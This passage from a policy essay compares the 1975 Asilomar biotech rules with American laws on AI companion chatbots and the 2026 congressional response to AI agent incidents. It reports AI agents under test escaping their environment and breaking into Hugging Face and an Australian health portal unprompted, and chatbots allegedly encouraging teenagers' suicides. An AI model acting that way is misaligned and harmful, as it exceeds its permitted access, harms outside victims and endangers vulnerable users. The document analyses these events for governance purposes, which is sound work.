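The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Berg chose the final list of about 150 participants, almost all of them molecular biologists, from the United States and twelve other countries. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

The scientists disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had signed the letter asking for a pause, now wanted to end it without the strict rules one working group proposed. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, got the same group to admit that its members had little experience handling dangerous germs. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits that might follow an accident, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up making the rules. Fredrickson thinks this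 made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. Health officials had rushed out their research regulations a year earlier for much the same reason.

The organisers stayed up that night to write a statement. Cohen protested at the final vote that he couldn't support a text without seeing its wording, but only four or five people voted against it. The published version, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), allowed most work to resume on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. Minimal-risk work required only the habits of a hospital laboratory, such as wearing a coat and not eating at the bench. For high risks, researchers had to work behind air locks in rooms kept at negative pressure, and shower on the way out. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside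 a laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. Some experiments had to wait, including any with toxin genes or DNA from the most dangerous germs. The organisers expected some of their estimates to be wrong, and they wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning and to change as scientists learned more.

### From guidelines to exemptions

The NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules. The full guidelines followed in June 1976, after sixteen months of debate over three drafts. According to NIH (1976), the guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and applied to the agency's own laboratories, grantees and contractors. Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that each type of experiment needed one of four levels of physical containment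 and one of three levels of biological containment. For the higher biological levels, researchers altered the bacteria so that, for instance, they died in sunlight or without a nutrient supplied only in the laboratory. A biosafety committee at each university oversaw the work.

Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines, but Congress did not make them law. Senators Kennedy and Javits, who had both pressed for rules on human experiments after Tuskegee, urged President Ford in July 1976 to see that everyone followed the guidelines. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills, and more than 100 witnesses testified. None of the bills reached the floor of either house. Talbot attributes this to disagreement over their provisions. The absence of any accident probably mattered too, since supporters of a bill had no victims to point to and their opponents had no urgent reason to act.

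By then the evidence had begun to favour looser rules. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that *E. coli* K-12, the weakened strain most laboratories used, was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a cause of disease. The NIH lowered the containment levels in December 1978 and created a procedure for anyone to propose further changes. It then amended the guidelines about every three months. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that about 80% of studies used K-12 and that the NIH exempted work with it in July 1981. That year David Baltimore, who had helped call for the pause, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The advisory committee eventually voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH money.

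The NIH took two and a half years to loosen its guidelines on recombinant DNA substantially, while social scientists waited half a century for some of the exemptions they wanted from committee review of research on human subjects. The guidelines were easier to change because they were not a statute and because the NIH paid for experiments to measure the risks. It is harder to say whether they prevented any harm. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant organisms without demonstrating a single hazard. (Jesse Gelsinger's death in 1999 came from a treatment he was given, not from an escaped organism.) That record could mean the precautions worked, but the Falmouth findings suggest that most experiments had posed little danger.

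### What Asilomar left out

Scholars still disagree about the meeting. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the historian Luis Campos sees three competing accounts of it. One presents it as a model of self-government, another as a needless disruption of science, and a third as an elitist exercise that shut other people out.

The third account has plenty of support. During the meeting, an activist group called Science for the People sent an open letter objecting that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely alone. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, criticised how the organisers had chosen the participants, limited the subjects for discussion and controlled dissent. He thought the organisers could have invited environmental and workers' health groups, though he admitted that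 they might then have lost control of the agenda.

One reply is that scientists did not make the final decision. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of local people studied them. The board, which included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. The city then allowed the research under a local ordinance. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* argues from this that self-policing was only a small part of a much larger public process. That may slightly overstate the case, since Talbot describes the Cambridge rules as basically the NIH guidelines with a few additions. But the board showed that people with no training in biology could reach a sensible decision about the research.

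The Asilomar statement also dealt only with safety, and did not mention biological weapons or the ethics of altering human genes. In 1982 the NIH's advisory committee considered adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop weapons, but decided not to because the 1972 treaty against biological weapons already covered them. This was legally reasonable, and NIH guidelines could not have bound foreign governments anyway, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that scientists avoided the subject. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* describes an anniversary meeting that included a broader group of people and put weapons on the agenda.

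The guidelines did not apply to companies that paid for their own research. In 1980 the NIH invited these companies to comply voluntarily. Fifty-one had registered their safety committees by 1983, and some had asked permission before producing insulin and other drugs in large quantities. Johnson says most of the industry chose to comply. But neither Johnson nor Talbot reports any inspections, and a company that ignored the guidelines had no federal grant to lose.

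### Whether AI developers could do the same

Berg and his colleagues were able to act early partly because there were so few of them. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that only a tiny number of people did this work in 1975, so they could more or less keep it under control. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so an agreement among them would cover much of the riskiest work, but it would not cover people who download a published model and modify it.

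AI has insiders willing to raise the alarm, as genetic engineering did. But most of the biologists depended on public money, which the NIH could withhold from anyone who broke the rules. Leading AI companies pay for their own research, like the private firms that the guidelines never bound. The biologists also had no products to sell, because the new techniques had as yet no practical application, according to the Asilomar organisers. A seven-month pause therefore delayed researchers and lost them some priority over their rivals, but it did not put anyone out of business. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, but the leading companies carried on.

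Biologists could also contain the danger physically. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, argues that physical things are much easier to govern than information. Governments can keep track of the chips and data centres that companies use to train AI, but a finished model is a file, which anyone who obtains it can copy. Evidence about risk also stays valid for longer in biology. K-12 was the same organism in 1981 as at the Falmouth workshop, so the NIH could safely rely on the earlier findings. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a test of one model may reveal little about the next.

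Vermeer thinks the approach biologists took might suit AI that is dangerous but widely accessible, provided people agree on the risks. That agreement did not last even in genetics. In 2015, scientists called for a halt to editing human embryos in ways that descendants would inherit. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies, in breach of Chinese regulations. Other researchers had known about the project and not stopped it.

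## Chatbots, teenagers' deaths and the laws on AI companions

The American laws on AI companions began more like the National Research Act than like the biologists' pause of 1974, when no one had fallen ill from the experiments. Two teenagers died by suicide after months of conversation with chatbots, their parents sued, newspapers printed some of the messages, and legislators responded. The deaths largely explain why these laws exist, but they explain the laws' contents much less well, because California's legislature cut its bill back in the same summer that the second death became public.

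### What people knew before the first lawsuit

A companion chatbot is an AI system that people talk to as they would to a friend, partner or therapist. Former Google researchers founded the best-known service, Character.AI, in 2021, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Its users invent characters and publish them for others to talk to. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT run on the same kind of language model, and many people confide in them too.

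Some of the risks were public well before anyone sued in the United States. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop using Italians' data, partly because of the danger to children. The next month a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had died by suicide after talking with a chatbot for weeks. Neither event led to an American law.

*SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the state's bill, quotes two more warnings from August 2024. OpenAI disclosed that some testers of its GPT-4o model had written as if they had a bond with it ("This is our last day together"). The company thought these remarks seemed harmless but wanted research on the effects over longer periods. In *MIT Technology Review*, Robert Mahari and Pat Pataranutaporn warned that companions that always agree with their users could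 be highly addictive, and that people might lose some of their ability to deal with other humans.

OpenAI had a few remarks from testers, which was much weaker evidence than the decades of autopsies the Public Health Service had from Tuskegee. The two August warnings were also mainly about attachment and isolation in users of any age, while the laws that followed are mostly about suicide and children.

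### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She alleged that he had withdrawn from ordinary life during months of sexualised conversations with a character from *Game of Thrones*, and that he had told it about his suicidal thoughts. In messages that the California Senate Judiciary Committee reprinted from press reports, the character objected in one exchange when he wrote about killing himself, but in the last one it encouraged him to "come home", apparently with no safeguard that could recognise what he meant.

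Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output, and Google argued that it had neither built nor run the service. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Character.AI settled several lawsuits over harm to teenagers. Garcia's was one of them, so her case never reached a jury and no court has ruled on whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. There is likewise no standing ruling on what killed Edward Nevin in San Francisco.

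Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 26 August (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him practical help in planning his death. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing stopped the conversations.

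OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the lawsuit that November. It said that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use. Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, since a program can repeatedly recommend a crisis line and still give dangerous replies in between. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

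Suicide usually has several causes, and two cases can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the overall rate. But the families could read the chats, so there is unusually good evidence of what the users and chatbots said to each other, whereas proof of what happened at Tuskegee was much harder to get.

More lawsuits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Many of the states' claims repeat ones that states had made against Meta over teenagers and social media. The same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

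### The response in Washington and at the companies

The federal government did little about companions after Garcia's lawsuit but moved quickly after the Raines'. On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they tested and monitored their chatbots' effects on children. The companies had to answer, but the orders did not accuse them of breaking the law or create new rules. Five days later Garcia and Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican.

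The Raine lawsuit may not fully explain the FTC's action. In mid-August, Reuters had revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Hawley had opened an investigation of Meta within a day or so. Because the two scandals came in the same month, it is hard to tell which one led the FTC to act, and it may have taken both.

On 28 October Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act. It would ban AI companions for minors, make companies verify every user's age, and require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. Companies could face criminal fines of up to $100,000 for knowingly offering minors a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct or encourages suicide.

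The companies changed their products sooner than Congress could change the law. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued and released them before the end of September. Parents could set hours when their child couldn't use ChatGPT and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress. That autumn, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In a statement that Giella quotes, the company described its measures as "more conservative than our peers". They were also stricter than the law California had just passed, which lets minors use AI companions.

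### What California required and what it dropped

Senator Steve Padilla introduced California's bill, SB 243, three months after Garcia sued. *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, gives the date as 30 January 2025. Padilla's published argument for the bill cites the death of "a teenager in Florida", so the Setzer case plainly helped to prompt the bill. The Raine case cannot have prompted it, because the state Senate passed the bill by 28 votes to 5 in June, almost three months before Raine's parents sued.

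The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered in April dealt mainly with suicide and addiction. California had already tried to address addiction in a law on social media feeds. Companies would have had to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from rewarding any user at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or from encouraging people to use them more. Every user would have received a reminder every three hours that the chatbot was not human. Outside auditors would have checked compliance.

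The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 243*, an analysis from July, still lists the audits and adds that companies would have to publish a summary of the results. When the Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1 on 10 September, it no longer contained the audits or the limits on addictive rewards. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) says the Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow" the bill. The Raines had sued two weeks before the vote, but the Assembly still passed a weaker bill, which suggests that public anger does not simply translate into stricter rules.

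The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), covers AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", except customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. They may not offer a companion unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must also publish details of the protocol and warn that companions may be unsuitable for some minors.

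The operator has further duties when it knows a user is a minor. It must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. But the law doesn't require age checks, so a company that avoids learning its users' ages has fewer obligations.

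Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Most of the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*, a law firm's summary. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and how many crisis referrals they made. The April version would have required them to count how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide, which would have been far more useful for judging whether the products were dangerous.

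It is unclear whether the law would have helped Raine. OpenAI says ChatGPT was already referring him to crisis services, so a legal duty to do so would have added little. A court would have to decide how well a company's protocol must work to satisfy the obligation to maintain one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that an earlier draft of the law was vague on this point.

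The Foundation also argued that limits on rewards would restrict speech, and that addiction to chatbots was not serious enough to justify them, especially for adults. Industry groups also opposed the bill, and a court had already blocked California's law on addictive feeds. These objections probably explain much of the narrowing. But the part on suicide survived because legislators could point to people who had died, while nobody had comparable evidence about dependence. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of, for instance, encouraging self-harm. He feared the bill might effectively ban teenagers from using the technology.

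### New York and the bills of 2026

New York had acted earlier, in a budget law of May 2025 that took effect that November. Operators of AI companions there must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also tell users that the companion is not human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. The law protects adults as well as children. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so bereaved families cannot sue under it. The law came after Setzer's death became public but before Raine's did, so only Setzer's can have influenced it.

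A year later, in June 2026, New York's legislators went further and gave final passage to a bill that bars companies from offering companions to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). In California, Padilla proposed extending his law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)*, the new bill would tighten the rules on sexual material for minors and faces the same industry opponents as the original law did.

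The House overwhelmingly approved a package of online safety bills for children on 29 June (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own, some of which deal with chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Both parties want to be seen protecting children from technology companies, which fits Culpepper and colleagues' finding that left and right react alike to corporate scandals. But Congress has not yet agreed on a text.

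In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) regards much of this as moral panic. States had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026. Ambrose thinks many of them copy measures that failed on social media, such as age verification and outright bans, and prefers parental controls and narrow safeguards against documented harms. That criticism applies better to the GUARD Act and New York's 2026 bill than to SB 243, which is already narrow. A focus on documented harms also risks overlooking slow ones, because they are hard to document and companies hold most of the data.

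McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports for NPR that technology companies are also helping to write state bills and have tried to word them so that some of their main products are exempt. The wording matters because California's law covers any system "capable of" meeting social needs, whereas New York's 2025 law covers systems designed to simulate a relationship. ChatGPT fits the first description much more easily. Even in California, the Future of Privacy Forum expects it to remain unclear which general-purpose products count (*Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*).

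### Adults and gradual harm

A third of young people surveyed in 2026 had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). The polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so few can be relying on chatbots alone. Young people in the United States, Canada and Britain were the least interested in AI, although American legislators have been very active on the subject.

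Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers warned that they couldn't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI makes them lonelier, or whether something else causes both.

Adults do this too, and often with general-purpose products. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a survey in which 27% of American adults who use the internet had social or emotional interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Of these, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, and 31% considered their chatbot a friend, which is roughly one in twelve of all adult internet users.

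The best evidence of gradual harm comes from an experiment with people who mostly weren't looking for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them. The fourteen-day group ended up slightly less lonely (estimated effect −0.10, p = 0.03) and spent more time with other people. Some explained that they had asked a person for help they would normally have sought from the AI.

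Because the researchers chose at random who gave up AI, the result avoids the main problem with Gallup's correlation. But the effect is small and barely statistically significant, and the participants knew which group they were in. The difference in loneliness was larger (−0.16) two weeks after people resumed using AI. That would be strange if using AI directly made people lonely, but less so if the break had led them to revive friendships or change their habits.

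Current laws do little to address an effect like this. A reminder every three hours doesn't help someone who asks ChatGPT twenty short questions a day instead of asking a colleague, and SB 243 exempts bots used only for productivity work. The suicide protocols give adults with mental illness slightly more protection, but neither California nor New York requires companies to detect delusions. The man in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions before it encouraged him to attempt suicide. A federal bill of June 2026 does mention "unhealthy emotional dependence", according to its sponsor's statement in Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), though again only in children.

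### The sale of the chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026) and began selling its assets. According to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026), these included private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The company also held risk scores for users it had flagged. Any rule that makes companies respond to suicidal messages gives them a reason to identify the senders, and so to create records that would be very damaging if misused.

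In November Character.AI chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed the day before. The bidder offered $10 million, and its proposed contract did not oblige it to keep the existing privacy protections. Character.AI wanted to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure. Harrison Dupré reports that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the sale depended on a court order moving the chats without asking users for further consent.

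The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, relying on state privacy law and on Character.AI's promise to users that it would not sell their data. They cited the companion-chatbot laws separately, to argue that a new owner could not take over the platform without the safeguards those laws require. SB 243 does not address who may buy a user's conversations, and its only privacy provision keeps personal information out of the annual reports. Legislators were thinking about what a chatbot might say to a child, and had no equivalent scandal about what a company might do with the child's replies.

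The bankruptcy also exposes a weakness in relying on private lawsuits. A family that wins damages from an insolvent company usually has to wait in line with other creditors and may collect only part of the money.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction at a much higher price, over $32 million in cash and other consideration, while Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence and certain other assets. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, said the new owner was committed to upholding its safety standards. The court still had to approve the sale, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that the states were still resisting it. They had asked for any chat that a user wrote as a minor to be protected. A court order that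 protected only users now registered as under 18 would not cover someone who confided in a chatbot at 15 and has since turned 18, or a child who gave a false age when signing up.

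## The American response to the AI agent incidents of 2026

Families who sued over chatbots could show legislators what a program had written to a child who later died. No deaths had prompted the federal bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. But in the summer of 2026, AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into other organisations' systems. Members of Congress soon cited the break-ins as a reason to legislate. By early December, three serious proposals were before Congress and none had become law. Legislators had written much of the content of these proposals before the public heard about any break-in.

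### From a voluntary framework to export controls

The Trump administration at first wanted to regulate AI as little as possible. Its action plan of July 2025 called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", as quoted in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an account of the summer by the law firm Spencer Fane. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the change began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cybersecurity. Officials had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security, and had mostly dealt with the subject by trying to override state safety laws. The announcement was about what a model could do, so the administration started to change its mind because of a possible harm.

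On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for companies to give the government access to a frontier model for 30 days before its release. The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". National security officials had until 1 August to work out how to decide which models the order covered.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government took a much more drastic step. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company had about 90 minutes to comply and no way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone.

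Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic found in its own tests that weaker models could do the same, and over 80 cybersecurity executives argued in an open letter that the danger was exaggerated. Almost three weeks after the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls. In return, Anthropic agreed, among other things, to let the government examine frontier models before release and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change", but did not say what changes would qualify.

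According to Spencer Fane, nobody had used Fable 5 to attack anyone. Officials acted on what a criminal might do with it, so the strongest federal action of the summer was anticipatory, though it was an order to one company and hardly a rule. They could act so quickly because Congress had already given them power over exports for other reasons. That power came with no public standard or hearing, and Bullock treats the episode as an argument for Congress to write a lawful process.

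Informal control continued after the models came back. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained in a policy blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

### The break-in at Hugging Face

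On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and research tools. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills. The models identified Hugging Face as a likely place to find the answers and broke in, although nobody had instructed them to. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and began to contain it before it knew that OpenAI was responsible.

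People who work on AI risk call an incident like this a warning shot, meaning it is alarming enough to prompt action but not catastrophic. Unlike the Amazon researchers' work, this incident had a real victim, and no person had chosen the target.

The 1 August deadline passed without any public sign of the process the executive order had called for. Two days later a group of senators wrote to the Secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce and other senior officials. Spencer Fane calls the letter bipartisan, though the five senators it names are all Democrats. The senators cited the break-in as proof that the government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge". They also criticized its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to restricting models, which they feared would drive customers to Chinese ones. They asked what standards and legal powers officials were relying on, which agencies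 made the decisions, and how a company could challenge them. A written procedure would answer both the complaint of passivity and the complaint of heavy-handedness.

More cases came out in the autumn. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, before its July disclosure, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September.

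Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). By November the government was planning tougher measures. If they become law, they will be easier to trace to a breach than measures in Washington, because the victim was the Australian government itself and its plans followed within a couple of months.

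The delay in disclosure matters as much as the breach. Australian officials went about three months without the information they needed to check what had happened to their portal. In the Tuskegee case, the doctors published their results for decades and the profession failed to object, whereas in 2026 the public depended almost entirely on a company's decision to publish, apart from some reporting duties under European and California law. Hugging Face had at least detected its own intruder, so the story might have come out anyway.

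### Warnings and opposition in September

In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that their own products could threaten human existence. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports several new efforts by members of both parties in the following week. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had introduced the GUARD Act on chatbots the year before, asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about whether agents could seriously damage computer systems.

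Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cited both the warnings and the rogue agents, and proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. On 16 September, ARI and a broad coalition, including Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate for the same two reasons. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits. They also complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

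President Trump was not persuaded, and in posts on 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, said that China would do nothing to hinder AI, and predicted that AI and data centres would drive more growth than oil or the internet. He wrote that the only guardrail needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"

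Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, as saying that companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate" and should slow down if they want to. He thought the fears of extinction were overstated, and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium on AI development.

Trump was right that the government already had a good deal of power, since one letter had taken two models offline in an afternoon. The break-in at Hugging Face happened regardless of people's motives for discussing it, though it is reasonable to be suspicious of an industry that asks for regulation. OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself, which gives some support to Johnson's faith in self-policing, but that support is weakened because the break-in happened during a test OpenAI was running. Johnson's objection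 to a moratorium was mostly irrelevant, because the main bill then before the House required safety plans, audits and incident reports rather than a general pause.

Congress did not act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. The Senate Majority Leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. On 15 September Thune said only that it remained to be seen whether his bill would get any traction. Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch.

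Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window for passing a law before the November elections was "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who wanted to require companies to build a "kill switch" into their models, told them that a broader bill would be impossible before the elections and probably for the rest of the year.

Legislators had a widely discussed problem and several finished proposals, but what Kingdon calls the politics stream was missing. That could change in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, though Trump could still veto bills. Five months is also short compared with earlier cases. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act more than a year after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and the National Research Act almost two years after the Tuskegee story.

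### Reaction to events and reaction to warnings

Some of the proposals responded to a particular event. After the OpenAI disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require powerful models to have a human-controlled off switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*). Without the break-in, Lieu and Moran would probably have found it much harder to interest anyone in such a bill.

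The sponsors of the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act present it as an answer to "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that over 1,300 people at the leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, signed in July. The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research if necessary. The bill would have a federal centre monitor how well AI systems develop further AI systems, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Its sponsors cited no accident and were concerned about a future danger. If Congress passed it, the bill would be anticipatory oversight in much the same sense as the biologists' pause of 1974, when insiders also raised the alarm.

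The September surge is harder to classify. It began within a week of the employees' warnings and about seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that the warnings prompted it, although Congress's usual August recess may explain some of the delay after the disclosure. Yet Hawley and Blumenthal cited incidents to justify their request. The warnings probably got politicians' attention, and the incidents gave them concrete examples to cite. People can dismiss either one on its own, a warning as a hoax, as Trump did, or a break-in as one company's careless test.

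The distinction also affects what goes into a law. People who have just read about the break-in will ask for off switches, reports and compensation, while those worried about AI that improves itself will want officials to watch research that has not hurt anyone, and perhaps to slow it down.

### What legislators had already drafted

Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which dates from the autumn of 2025, the Energy Department would test advanced models before release, and a company that refused to take part could not deploy its model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* gives the penalty as at least $1 million a day. Under the text reproduced by Congress.wiki, the department would also look for "scheming behaviors" and self-replication, and recommend licensing requirements. The bill had been waiting for about a year when the two senators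 invoked rogue agents in September 2026 to ask for a vote, so they were acting like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, who attach existing proposals to new problems.

The main House proposal also predates the public incidents, though by a smaller margin. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The text is dated 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic and seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office, large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents, submit to outside audits and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. The sponsors openly took these ideas from state laws and wanted to make them national standards.

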